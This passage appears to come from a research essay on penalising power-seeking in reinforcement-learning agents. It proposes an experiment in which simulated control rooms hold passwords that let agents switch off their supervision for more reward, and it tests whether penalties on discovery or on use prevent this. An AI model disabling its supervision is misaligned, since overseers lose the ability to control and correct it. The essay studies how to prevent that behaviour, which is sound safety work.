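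Garg and colleagues use the finished estimator to send agents towards states with more possible futures, and report that this improves exploration. A designer could reverse the sign and penalize agents for entering those states. With the estimator fixed, a state's score wouldn't rise just because the agent had learned something. However, the training keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, so the estimator could miss a dangerous option that nobody in the records had tried, the kind a designer would most want it to find.

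### An experiment that could decide the matter

None of these experiments compares agents that are penalised for discovery with agents that aren't. A suitable experiment could use simulated control rooms whose wiring changes between episodes, so that agents always have something to learn. Notes in each room would explain the buttons. In some rooms, pressing the wrong button would cause permanent damage. In others, the notes would also include a password that lets the agent earn more reward by switching off its supervision. The researchers would record the harm but leave it out of the reward, as Turner and colleagues did with side effects.

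Researchers would train one group of agents without a penalty, one with a charge for every rise in measured power, one with ordinary AUP, and one with a charge only for use. They would try several weights for each penalty and compare groups that did equally well at their tasks. Otherwise, a heavy penalty could look safe only because it made the agents do nothing.

Counting accidents and misused passwords separately would show which kind of harm each penalty prevents. The results would favour penalising discovery if agents penalised for it misused fewer passwords and had no more accidents, but would favour exempting it if those agents had more accidents and the penalty for use already prevented most misuse.

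The researchers should then give every agent the contents of the notes without charge and test it again. If the agents that were charged for discovery now misuse passwords as often as the others, the charge had made them safer only by keeping them ignorant, and they would have stayed safer only until somebody told them the password.
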